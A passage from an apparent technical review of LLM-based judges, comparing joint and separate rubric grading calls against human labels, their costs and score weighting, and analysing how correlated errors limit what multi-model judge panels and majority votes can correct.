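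### Judges confuse criteria even in separate calls

If neighbouring criteria caused all of the confusion, a judge that saw only one criterion would have none. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found a good deal of it. They damaged 1,000 short texts in 18 ways, each meant to affect one quality and leave the others alone. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged versions on 11 criteria, one at a time. These are the average falls in four of the scores:

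| Damage to the text | Grammar | Coherence | Simplicity | Agreement with the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 |

In one example, the original text summarises a conversation in which a man learns that other tablets are better than Apple's. In the damaged version, he learns that Apple is the best brand. The sentence is still grammatical, but contradictions like this one lowered a text's grammar score by 2.78 points on average. Spelling mistakes also lowered the coherence score far more than putting the sentences in the wrong order did.

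GPT-4 was better at detecting damage to the criterion being judged, but its judgments were also more affected by damage to the others. The same confusion appeared when the prompt contained no criterion, so these judges seem to have applied a default standard of quality, in which grammar and factual agreement counted heavily, whatever the prompt specified. Explicitly telling them to use only the stated criterion brought small, unreliable improvements.

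GPT-4 also wrote the damaged texts, and some edits may have affected more than one quality. Hu, Gao and colleagues checked this by having 40 people assess a sample. When these people had detailed definitions of the criteria, their judgements matched the intended effects 94.4% of the time, so unintended effects of the edits cannot explain most of the results. The age of the models is a bigger limitation, because newer judges may separate the criteria better.

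Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe this as a problem of discriminant validity, a social science term for whether a measure of one thing is unaffected by others. A judge can agree well with people about which texts are good and still have no valid measure of grammar, in which case its advice about what to fix would be useless.

### Is "overload" the right word?

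When You et al. blame joint grading on "cognitive overload", they imply that a judge can handle only so many criteria at once. The alternative explanation is leakage, in which text that bears on one criterion affects the verdict on another. Both could occur in the same judge, but a capacity limit should cause no trouble with short rubrics and more as they get longer, while leakage can begin with just two criteria. A capacity limit also would not explain confusion when the judge assesses only one criterion.

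On ResearchQA, Qwen3-32B's joint scores moved further from its separate scores as criteria were added, but by less each time. The average absolute difference was 0.203 points with two criteria, 0.335 with four and 0.362 with eight. With one criterion, the joint and separate calls are the same, so the difference starts at almost zero. More than half of the difference at eight criteria was already there at two, and the last four criteria together added only 0.027. If the judge had become overloaded somewhere between two and eight criteria, the increases should have become larger as the list grew.

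The last of those three figures is somewhat uncertain, because nearly all of the full-match rates that *Mitigating Rubric Interference* gives for eight criteria are multiples of 1/37, which suggests that this comparison had only 37 questions. A larger sample might show a steeper rise. On HealthBench, though, the share of Qwen3-32B's verdicts that matched its separate calls barely changed, from 89.5% with two criteria to 88.4% with eight. The share fell more for the smallest models. Llama 3.1 8B's dropped from 79.7% to 73.3%, so weaker judges may have something more like a limit on how many criteria they can handle at once.

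Newer judges also show no clear link between rubric length and how often verdicts change when criteria are judged together. Two of the datasets that Rao and Callison-Burch used, one in chemistry and one in medicine, have only yes/no criteria. The chemistry answers had an average of 6.8 criteria and the medical answers 2.0, but GPT-5.6 Luna's joint and separate verdicts matched 88.2% of the time on both. For the other two judges, the match rate was 1.3 and 3.2 percentage points lower on chemistry than on medicine. The comparison is rough because the datasets also differ in subject matter, but a rubric more than three times as long made little difference.

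Changing the order of the criteria, but not their number, altered about 10% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts on HealthBench and 26% on ResearchQA. Leakage easily explains this, because a new order changes which verdicts come before which, but overload might too, if the judge neglects whichever criteria come last. The effect of irrelevant criteria is harder to interpret. If leakage depended mainly on meaning, a criterion from an unrelated conversation should do less harm than a related one, but nobody has compared equal numbers of each.

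A judge might also give coarser verdicts in a joint call because it reasons less about each criterion. The models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested reason before they answer. In joint calls, GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning fell from about 100 tokens per verdict to 51, Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 596 to 391 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 789 to 521. Some of this reduction is harmless, because the judge needs to work through the answer only once. But the judge may also miss some faults because it reasons too little, even when it is nowhere near a limit. If so, the remedy would be to ask for more reasoning. However, reasoning alone did not remove interference in the one model with a direct comparison. Qwen3-14B's joint and separate scores on ResearchQA matched 76.5% of the time when it reasoned first and 76.8% when it did not.

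For rubrics of up to about ten criteria, "interference" describes the problem better than "overload". Longer rubrics could still overload a judge. Some HealthBench conversations have as many as 32 criteria, but the interference study used at most ten from each, so it did not test longer rubrics.

A developer who blamed overload might split a rubric of eight criteria into two lists of four. On ResearchQA, that split would have left more than nine tenths of the difference between joint and separate scores. Putting each criterion in its own call removes the influence of the other criteria, but not that of the judge's general impression of the answer. Separate calls also don't guarantee better verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues found that when judges had to explain their choices, separate calls matched people's labels slightly less well than joint ones.

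## Whether one criterion per call gives more accurate verdicts

When a judge gives one verdict in a joint call and another in a separate call, at least one of them is wrong, but the change doesn't show which. The separate verdict may look like the natural standard because no other criterion can influence it, but it can still be wrong for other reasons. Finding out which is better takes an outside reference, such as human labels. For any one judge,

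joint accuracy − separate accuracy = P(only the joint verdict is right) − P(only the separate verdict is right)

Many verdicts can change while accuracy stays nearly the same. Rao and Callison-Burch compared GPT-5.6 Luna's verdicts on medical chatbot replies from HealthBench with those of physicians. About 48 of its 406 verdicts differed between joint and separate calls. Accuracy was 70.4% in separate calls and 70.9% in joint ones, so the joint calls corrected about 25 verdicts and made about 23 correct ones wrong.

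A judge can become more consistent but less accurate. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* describes training judges to give the same verdicts when they assess several criteria in one call as when they assess each criterion in its own call. On HealthBench, this training raised Qwen3-8B's consistency from 81.9% to 87.4% but lowered the agreement of its joint verdicts with GPT-4.1, the reference judge, from 77.3% to 73.1%.

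### Evidence for separate calls

The strongest evidence for separate calls comes from *Multi-Crit*. This benchmark has 425 prompts with images, each with two answers, and 1,425 human verdicts on single criteria. In 74% of the prompts, people preferred different answers on different criteria. Four judges graded the same pairs twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with all the criteria in a joint call. The table gives their accuracy on single criteria and the share of conflicts they resolved by getting both verdicts right. The figures are percentages, with separate calls before the arrow and joint calls after it.

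| Judge | Accuracy, open-ended tasks | Conflicts resolved, open-ended | Accuracy, reasoning tasks | Conflicts resolved, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6 → 64.9 | 44.9 → 26.4 | 69.8 → 63.2 | 55.2 → 34.5 |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 → 70.4 | 38.5 → 43.5 | 77.4 → 79.6 | 56.6 → 61.6 |
| o4-mini | 69.7 → 68.8 | 43.1 → 40.1 | 80.9 → 75.6 | 65.8 → 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7 → 67.1 | 37.9 → 41.1 | 73.1 → 71.0 | 52.3 → 40.2 |

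GPT-4o did worse in joint calls on every measure. On open-ended tasks, it resolved barely more than the 25% of conflicts expected from tossing a coin for each criterion. It also detected trade-offs less often. Among open-ended prompts that had a conflict, it gave different verdicts on at least one pair of conflicting criteria for 66% in separate calls, but only 39% in joint calls.

The other judges do not show the same pattern. With joint calls, GPT-5 improved on almost every measure, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on reasoning tasks and had mixed results on open-ended ones. Averaged over the four judges, accuracy with joint calls was unchanged on open-ended tasks and about three points lower on reasoning tasks. Each judge ran once in each mode and the paper gives no margins of error, so changes of two points could be due to chance, but the falls in GPT-4o's conflict scores are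 too large for that.

One example shows how a joint call can go wrong. A user asked for a man's age as a single ten-year bracket, along with his hair colour and style. One answer gave "30s" but invented "period attire" that the photo did not show. The other gave an age range across two decades but invented nothing. In separate calls, o4-mini preferred the first answer for completeness and the second for factuality, as people did. In the joint call, it preferred the first answer on both. When assessing factuality, it repeated the complaint about the age range, which had nothing to do with invented details. It had also just praised the "period attire" as useful context and did not count it as an invention.

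*Multi-Crit* also counts how often a judge gets every criterion for a prompt right. On open-ended tasks, o4-mini did this more often in joint calls (36.8%) than in separate calls (32.8%), even though it resolved fewer conflicts between criteria. A judge can produce this result by applying a general impression of the answers to every criterion. In 31% of the open-ended prompts, people's preferences on the different criteria do not conflict, so a judge that always identified the better answer and repeated that verdict for every criterion could get all of those prompts right. That 31% is close to the best score of any judge in separate calls. On reasoning tasks, only 13% of the prompts lack a conflict, so repeating one verdict helps much less, and o4-mini's share of fully correct prompts fell from 53.2% in separate calls to 45.2% in joint calls.

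### Where separate calls brought no gain

Mikhailov and colleagues found no such advantage when their twelve judges compared answers in seven languages. They measured agreement with people by macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores on "A", "B" and "tie" so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Without written explanations, separate calls lowered macro-F1 by 0.2 points on average. When the judges had to explain each verdict, separate calls lowered it for every judge, by an average of 3.0 points. The average drop was still 2.3 points among the seven judges that reliably returned readable verdicts.

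Longer explanations did not help. Judges wrote an average of 65 tokens per criterion in separate calls and 33 in joint ones, although both prompts asked for one or two sentences. A judge that writes at length about one criterion may miss a tie because it exaggerates a small difference. The larger fall in accuracy (4.9 points, compared with 3.0 for macro-F1) fits this idea, because people called a tie in about half of all verdicts and accuracy gives more weight than macro-F1 to the most common label. Requesting explanations in separate calls also did the most harm on truthfulness, where ties are common. But it did less harm on safety, where almost every pair is a tie, so missed ties can't fully explain the drop.

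The design may have favoured joint calls slightly. Mikhailov and colleagues tested three prompts for each language in joint calls, then shortened the best one for separate calls. Separate calls might have done better with a prompt written for single criteria. A better prompt could easily reverse a difference of 0.2 points, but the choice of prompt is a less likely explanation for a loss of 3.0 points that occurred with all twelve judges.

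The interference study compared four untrained judges with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench:

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4.1, separate calls | Agreement with GPT-4.1, joint calls |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The two smallest judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often in joint calls, and the two larger ones slightly less often. If long rubrics overloaded weak judges, the smallest should have lost the most agreement in joint calls. But agreement with GPT-4.1 is weaker evidence than agreement with human labels, because GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes. The paper doesn't specify whether GPT-4.1 graded the criteria jointly or separately. If it graded them jointly, its verdicts could contain some of the same interference, which would favour the judges' joint verdicts.

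### Accuracy on nine sets of human labels

Rao and Callison-Burch provide the broadest comparison, with three recent judges on nine sets of human-labelled material. Although many verdicts changed between joint and separate calls, accuracy usually held steady. In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the two modes were equally accurate to within five points, and in seven the data were too sparse to tell. The remaining four showed a clear difference:

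| Judge | Material | Criteria per item | Accuracy, separate calls | Change in joint calls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Learners' essays | 6 | 14.1% | +5.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Learners' essays | 6 | 29.8% | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Answers to everyday questions | 3 | 71.6% | −5.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Assistants' replies | 4 | 54.6% | −4.5 |

With 27 comparisons, one or two would look significant by chance. After Rao and Callison-Burch corrected for this, only the two gains on essays remained significant in their main test. Across all nine sets, joint calls raised Luna's accuracy by 1.5 points and Gemini's by 1.4, but without the essays both changes were slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed no clear change on any set.

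The gains on essays may be weak evidence that the judges understood the criteria better. Both judges were much harsher than the human raters. On a five-level scale, Luna's scores were on average 1.28 levels too low in separate calls and 1.05 too low in joint calls. A judge that is too strict will match more labels just by becoming more lenient. Nearly half of the raters' averages also fell halfway between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up, which favored more lenient scoring.

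Luna's accuracy did not improve on every quality either. It rose from 13% to 31% for syntax and from 8% to 19% for phraseology, but fell from 45% to 33% for cohesion. A halo effect could produce this pattern. If the joint call pulled all six scores towards a common level, accuracy would rise for the qualities that Luna had marked most harshly and fall for a quality that it had marked about right.

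The two clear losses came from short rubrics, one with three criteria and one with four. The longest rubric, which had ten criteria for judging a whole dialogue, produced no clear change for any judge, though it was tested on only 25 dialogues. These results are further evidence against the idea that the number of criteria is the main problem.

The choice of judge usually affected accuracy more than the choice between separate and joint calls. On HealthBench, Gemini was about nine points more accurate than Luna in separate calls, while switching to joint calls changed each judge's accuracy by no more than half a point.

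### Why the results conflict

Halo should distort verdicts most when the criteria disagree, and the test materials differ in how often that happens. Such conflicts occur in most of the prompts in *Multi-Crit*, which selected for them, but in only 10% of the pairs that Mikhailov and colleagues used. Joint calls could therefore make verdicts on conflicts much less accurate with little effect on the average accuracy for ordinary answers. Those conflicts may matter most to a developer who wants to know what to fix in an answer.

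The human labels could also favour one kind of call. The annotators for *Multi-Crit* judged one criterion at a time, as a judge does in separate calls, while those for Mikhailov and colleagues filled in all five criteria on one form, as a judge does in a joint call. If people's impressions also spread from one criterion to the next, labels collected on one form will contain some halo, and a judge with a similar halo will match them better. This can't explain every result, since GPT-5 did better on *Multi-Crit* in joint calls. Asking the same people to label the same pairs both ways would show how much the labelling method matters.

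### How the rest of the rubric can help

The interference study acknowledges that some influence from other criteria is useful, but its measure counts every changed verdict as an inconsistency, whether the change made the verdict more or less accurate.

One benefit of listing criteria together is that each helps clarify what the others cover. A judge that rates only the clarity of the answer about the sky may subtract points for omitting the sunset, because an incomplete explanation can seem unclear. If completeness is also listed, the judge can see that the omission belongs under that criterion.

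A hierarchical rubric, which groups narrow criteria under broad headings, gives the judge more context of this kind. Suppose a criterion with negative points reads "mentions reflection from the sea", and an answer mentions this idea only to reject it. A judge given only the criterion could reasonably mark it as met. If the prompt also includes the criterion's heading, "factual errors", the judge can tell that an answer should lose points only for presenting the idea as true.

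A developer could keep this context and still ask for one verdict per call by showing the criterion's heading or even the full rubric. The judge would then have no earlier verdicts to copy, although the list of criteria could still influence it. None of the four studies tried this. Comparing this setup with ordinary joint and separate calls would show how much interference comes from the list and how much from earlier verdicts.

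### Yes/no checklists

Making criteria more specific can also reduce confusion between them. The judge can check separately whether the answer explains why the sky is blue and why sunsets are red, instead of rating completeness from 1 to 5. A general impression of the answer is less likely to affect a check for a particular statement. Rao and Callison-Burch cite *CheckEval* (2025), in which checklists of this kind raised agreement.

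Their own results suggest that joint calls are fairly safe with such lists. The chemistry and medical sets use only yes/no criteria, and in all six comparisons on them the two modes were equally accurate to within five points. Joint calls changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.2 points. However, none of these rubrics has more than eight criteria.

The judges were about equally accurate in the two modes, but in both they were wrong on about a fifth to a third of these yes/no criteria. HealthBench's developers had refined its criteria to suit their grader, so a newly written checklist may work less well. A checklist also covers only the faults its author thought of, so an answer could pass every item and still contain a serious mistake.

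### What separate calls cost

Using separate calls raises the cost by much less than it raises the number of requests. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 4.9 times as many requests with separate calls as with joint ones (5,003 versus 1,021), but the bill was only 1.82 times as high for GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.23 times for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The full set of verdicts from Gemini cost $20.59 with separate calls and $11.52 with joint ones.

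The reason is that developers pay for the text a model writes as well as for the text it reads, and a judge writes some reasoning and a verdict for every criterion in either mode. For Gemini, written text made up 60% of the cost of separate calls. Joint calls cut the text it read to 34% of the original amount, but the text it wrote only to 71%. The cost of joint calls relative to separate ones was therefore

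0.40 × 0.34 + 0.60 × 0.71 ≈ 0.56

which makes separate calls about 1.79 times as expensive. The ratio tends to grow with the length of the rubric, though much more slowly than the number of calls. With ten criteria per dialogue, separate calls cost Gemini 2.47 times as much as joint ones.

Some providers also charge less for text at the start of a request that matches recent requests. In this study each request gave the criterion before the answer, so the discount covered little more than the general instructions, and Luna's calls were charged full price for the same answer each time. Putting the answer first and the criterion last should extend the discount to the answer in later calls, although Rao and Callison-Burch did not test this order.

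The extra cost is small if a developer is checking a few hundred answers. It is harder to justify during reinforcement learning, where a judge may grade many thousands, because the bill nearly doubles with no clear gain in average accuracy.

### Combining the scores

Even if every verdict on a single criterion is correct, the developer still has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose that a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5:

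| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 3 |
| Completeness | 2 | 5 |
| Clarity | 4 | 4 |
| Total, equal weights | 11 | 12 |
| Total, accuracy counted twice | 16 | 15 |

Answer B wins with equal weights, and answer A wins if accuracy counts twice. Neither result is a mistake by the judge. A developer can also change the weights by accident. Splitting completeness into two criteria, one for the blue sky and one for the sunset, would count it twice and put answer B further ahead.

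A criterion's assigned weight can also differ from its effect on the ranking. Clarity doesn't affect the choice above because both answers have the same clarity score. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators nearly always called a tie on safety, so an equally weighted safety criterion would seldom affect which answer wins. When two answers did differ on safety, better scores on other criteria could outweigh the difference. A developer who considers some answers unacceptable can require every answer to meet a safety standard instead of adding safety to the total.

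Separate calls may help with the total even when they do not improve the individual verdicts. If the errors on n criteria have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in the mean score is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging scores across criteria partly cancels independent errors, but not errors that come from one general impression. In Sunkavalli's test with five criteria per essay, the median correlation between residuals was 0.31 in joint calls and 0.16 in separate ones. If those residuals were entirely error, and errors on single criteria were equally large in both modes, separate calls would reduce the typical error in the mean score by about 14%. This estimate is rough because some of the correlation may reflect real links between the qualities.

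A developer can avoid choosing weights by asking the judge for an overall verdict, but that hides the weighting inside the judge. Developers can instead estimate the weights from people's overall ratings. *LLM-Rubric* (2024), which Rao and Callison-Burch cite, does something similar by fitting a model that predicts each person's labels from the judge's answers. Such a model can also correct for a judge that is uniformly too harsh, as Luna was with the essays. But it needs human labels for the specific task, and it reflects the priorities of the people who supplied them.

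## What a vote among several judges can correct

Even if each criterion gets its own call, a single model that overrates polished answers can overrate them in every call. A panel uses several models as judges. They answer the same question without seeing one another's verdicts, and the evaluator averages their scores or takes a majority vote. This helps more when the judges make different mistakes.

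### What averaging removes

Suppose that n judges score the same set of answers, and that judge i's score for an answer is

scoreᵢ = q + b + eᵢ

As before, q is the answer's true quality, but b is now a bias that all the judges share, and eᵢ is the rest of judge i's error. The errors eᵢ average zero over many answers, but they are not necessarily random. For example, a judge that misreads one particular answer on every call has a large eᵢ for that answer. Each eᵢ has variance s², and any two judges' eᵢ have correlation r.

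When the evaluator averages the scores, the error is b plus the mean of the eᵢ. The variance of that mean has the same form as for scores averaged across criteria, with n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs², all divided by n²:

(ns² + n(n − 1)rs²) / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding the squared bias gives the panel's mean squared error:

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding judges shrinks only the term that contains n. With five judges and r = 0.5, the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, so the panel keeps 60% of a single judge's variance and all of b². Five judges with independent errors would keep only 20% of the variance. The five correlated judges reduce variance only as much as 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent judges would. In general, this effective number is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). It never exceeds 1/r, so at r = 0.5 even a thousand judges reduce variance less than two independent judges would.

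### What a majority vote adds

Many judges return a choice instead of a score. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote raises accuracy to 78.4%. If they always make the same mistakes, accuracy stays at 70%. Between these extremes, the result depends on how much their mistakes overlap. A common model, the beta-binomial, assumes that some questions are harder than others for every judge. Under this model, a correlation of 0.5 between judges reduces the majority's accuracy to 71.4%, so most of the gain is lost.

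A vote can also be less accurate than a single judge. Suppose three judges are all swayed by invented citations, so that each is right only 40% of the time on a certain kind of question. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, the majority will be right only 35.2% of the time. A vote can also lower accuracy when some judges are better than others. If one judge is 90% accurate, the other two are 70% accurate, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 86.8% of the time, which is better than the average judge but worse than the best one.

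### The first panels

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, argued for panels at a time when GPT-4 was the usual judge. Their panel had three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R (the researchers worked at Cohere), Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For questions with a known answer, each judge decided whether a model's response matched the reference, and the majority won. For Chatbot Arena questions, the researchers averaged the judges' scores on a five-point scale.

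On three sets of factual questions, they measured agreement with human annotators by Cohen's kappa:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, but voting explains little of its lead. On Natural Questions, where the lead was largest, every member beat GPT-4 on its own. The panel's kappa was 0.014 higher than its best member's on Natural Questions, 0.004 higher on TriviaQA, and 0.006 lower on HotpotQA. GPT-4 also did badly partly because of its prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to "overthink", its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

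The panel's ranking of models was also closer than GPT-4's to that of Chatbot Arena's users, with a Kendall correlation of 0.778 against 0.667. This statistic is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The reported values are consistent with a ranking of nine models, which has 36 pairs. If there were nine, the panel agreed with the users on 32 pairs, Haiku on 31 and GPT-4 on 30.

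The panel's clearest benefits were less bias and lower cost. On questions that required several searches, the differences between the panel's estimates of models' accuracy and the human figures had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. On one of the two question sets, each judge that was also being tested overestimated its own accuracy more than the other judges did. The panel cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30, so the panel was seven to eight times cheaper.

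### How often current judges make the same mistakes

Later studies compare panels with what independent judges would achieve. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on four tasks. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations fits a story better. For these three tasks, 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The fourth task, RewardBench, has pairs of answers with a fixed correct choice.

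| Task | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel did clearly worse than the best judge on three tasks and tied with it on MNLI. But an evaluator without labelled examples doesn't know which judge is best, and the best judge differed between tasks. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the vote was 4.5 points more accurate than a judge picked at random would be on average.

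Disagreement among people about the right label could explain some of the shared errors. If 55 of 100 people chose one label and 45 another, all the judges that choose the minority label are marked wrong together. Kohli's prediction for independent judges accounts for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed, but at least two thirds of the shortfall remained on every dataset. The average correlation between judges' errors was also higher on RewardBench (0.44), which has fixed answers, than on MNLI (0.39).

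Mikhailov and colleagues found similar overlap on ordinary chatbot answers. Their five best judges agreed with one another more (a kappa of 0.46) than with people (0.28). When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong on 69% of the same comparisons, against 38% of comparisons overall. If the judges have similar error rates, these two figures give the correlation between their errors:

r = (0.69 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.5

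That is the value in the worked example, so these five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones.

The majority vote of five judges scored 48.9 on macro-F1, slightly below the 49.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, but above the other four members, which scored between 44.3 and 46.8. Larger panels did worse, with 46.5 for nine judges and 45.7 for all twelve, because the additional judges were weaker.

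On 8.9% of comparisons, all five judges gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed. In 57% of these cases, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. A vote cannot correct a shared tendency to pick a winner instead of calling a tie. Some of the judges' shared errors may instead be labeling errors, because a wrong label makes every correct judge look wrong.

### Different kinds of judges can still fail together

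Rao and Callison-Burch checked whether language-model judges make the same errors as Jev, a typed decision model that writes no reasoning. They took the 12 verdicts on which Jev was most confidently wrong from each of seven datasets. Three language-model judges had also graded these 84 cases, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. About 50.3% would have matched if the errors had been independent, based on how often each judge gives the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and human label. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

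The overlap is greatest among confident errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the language-model judges repeated its answer 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected on six datasets, and 9 points more often on learners' essays. Some of the confident errors may also be defensible verdicts, since raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 cases that several people had rated. Still, when Rao and Callison-Burch took the median verdict of each panel of judges, no panel was significantly more accurate than its most accurate member.

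Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between errors on MNLI averaged 0.44 for judges of the same family and 0.39 for judges of different families, and the three most similar pairs all joined judges from different families. Mikhailov and colleagues also found that judges of the same family agreed about as much as other pairs, except for two closely related Llama models.

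The difference was larger in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check machine-written labels for online products. Errors among its 21 judge configurations correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, and adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The whole panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every individual judge. Voting can therefore still help when the effective number of votes is low, although the gain is smaller.

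Errors overlap most when all the votes come from one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports correlations between repeated verdicts of 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. The judges were tested on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

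That small gain is within the margin of error, and a judge that is right less than half the time is an unusual test of voting. A majority of five independent votes, each 46.3% accurate, would be right only 43% of the time, so correlation between the votes reduced the loss of accuracy here. The study's better evidence is that the beta-binomial model, given the measured correlations, predicted the accuracy of these panels to within two points, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine. Panels of different models were also less accurate than independence would predict.

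### More judges or better-chosen judges

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) enlarged the panel to 32 judges on the same three language tasks Kohli used. They compared the judges' votes with the spread of human opinion on each item, such as 60% for one label and 40% for another. The 32 judges matched that spread about as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. The researchers project that 32 more judges would add the equivalent of at most 0.12 of a person.

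This is a stricter test than choosing the right label, because a panel that unanimously picks the majority label misses the 40% who disagreed. By the usual measure, which counts right and wrong answers, the 32 judges were worth about two independent votes, roughly the same as Kohli's nine judges.

Li and colleagues also split the panel's error into a constant part and a part that varies from item to item. The constant part, which corresponds to b² in the formula above, made up only 11.3% of the error on MNLI, 4.8% on SNLI and 0.1% on AlphaNLI. The main obstacle on these tasks was therefore the judges' tendency to misjudge the same items, rather than a uniform leaning towards one label. An evaluator could correct a uniform leaning by subtracting a constant, but to correct item-specific errors they would need to know which items the judges got wrong.

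The most accurate judges do not necessarily make the best panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with judges whose errors were less similar. For both panel sizes on each of four datasets, they found a replacement that made the vote 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and those they added ranked between fifteenth and thirty-second. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

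Kohli's results show the same redundancy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points.

### Which biases a mixed panel cancels

The formula for the panel's error assumes that every judge has the same bias. If the biases differ, averaging replaces b with their mean:

b̄ = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n

Combining several judges cancels biases that run in opposite directions, but only averages a bias the judges share. Soumik measured padding scores for five judges, which ranged from +0.44 to −0.12 and averaged +0.18. A panel of all five would favour padding less than its worst members do, but more than GPT-4o does by itself.

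A panel of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 would do better on length, with an average of about +0.03, because their opposite preferences nearly cancel out. But all three favoured markdown over plain prose, with an average of +0.50, so the panel would still be strongly biased towards formatting. These figures are averages of the judges' separate scores. The result of a majority vote would also depend on which pairs each judge got wrong.

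Averaging is a promising way to correct for general harshness or leniency because these vary so much between models. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and compared the ratings with people's. Each model tended to rate too high or too low, usually in the same direction on both tasks. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity.

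If the three models' offsets were independent and centred on zero, averaging would shrink the typical offset by 1 − 1/√3, or 42%. The observed reduction is close to that, so the offsets seem to have been largely unrelated. But they were small even before averaging, when the average judge was off by 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity on a seven-point scale.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend using two or three models, and more for highly subjective tasks, because the choice of model and prompt changed the toxicity ratings more than the sentiment ratings. But averaging three models reduced the error by about the same proportion on both tasks, so the argument for a larger panel on subjective tasks depends on there being more error to remove. It also depends on the extra judges erring in different directions, which the studies of shared mistakes give reason to doubt.

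A mixed panel should also reduce self-preference. If one of three judges gives its own family's answers a bonus of d points and the other two do not, the bonus raises those answers' average score by d/3. If every family under test had one judge on the panel and the bonuses were equally large, they would cancel in comparisons between those families. Models from families without a judge would still be at a disadvantage.

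Judges can also favour a model because they share its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used the answers of one model, the judge, as the key for grading other models. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own family. It also underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. A panel corrects these errors only if most of its members answer the question correctly.

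### Combining votes when judges share a preference

An evaluator can sometimes remove a shared preference if the judges have it to different degrees. Suppose that two judges' scores depend on quality q and length ℓ as follows:

A = q + 0.4ℓ and B = q − 0.1ℓ

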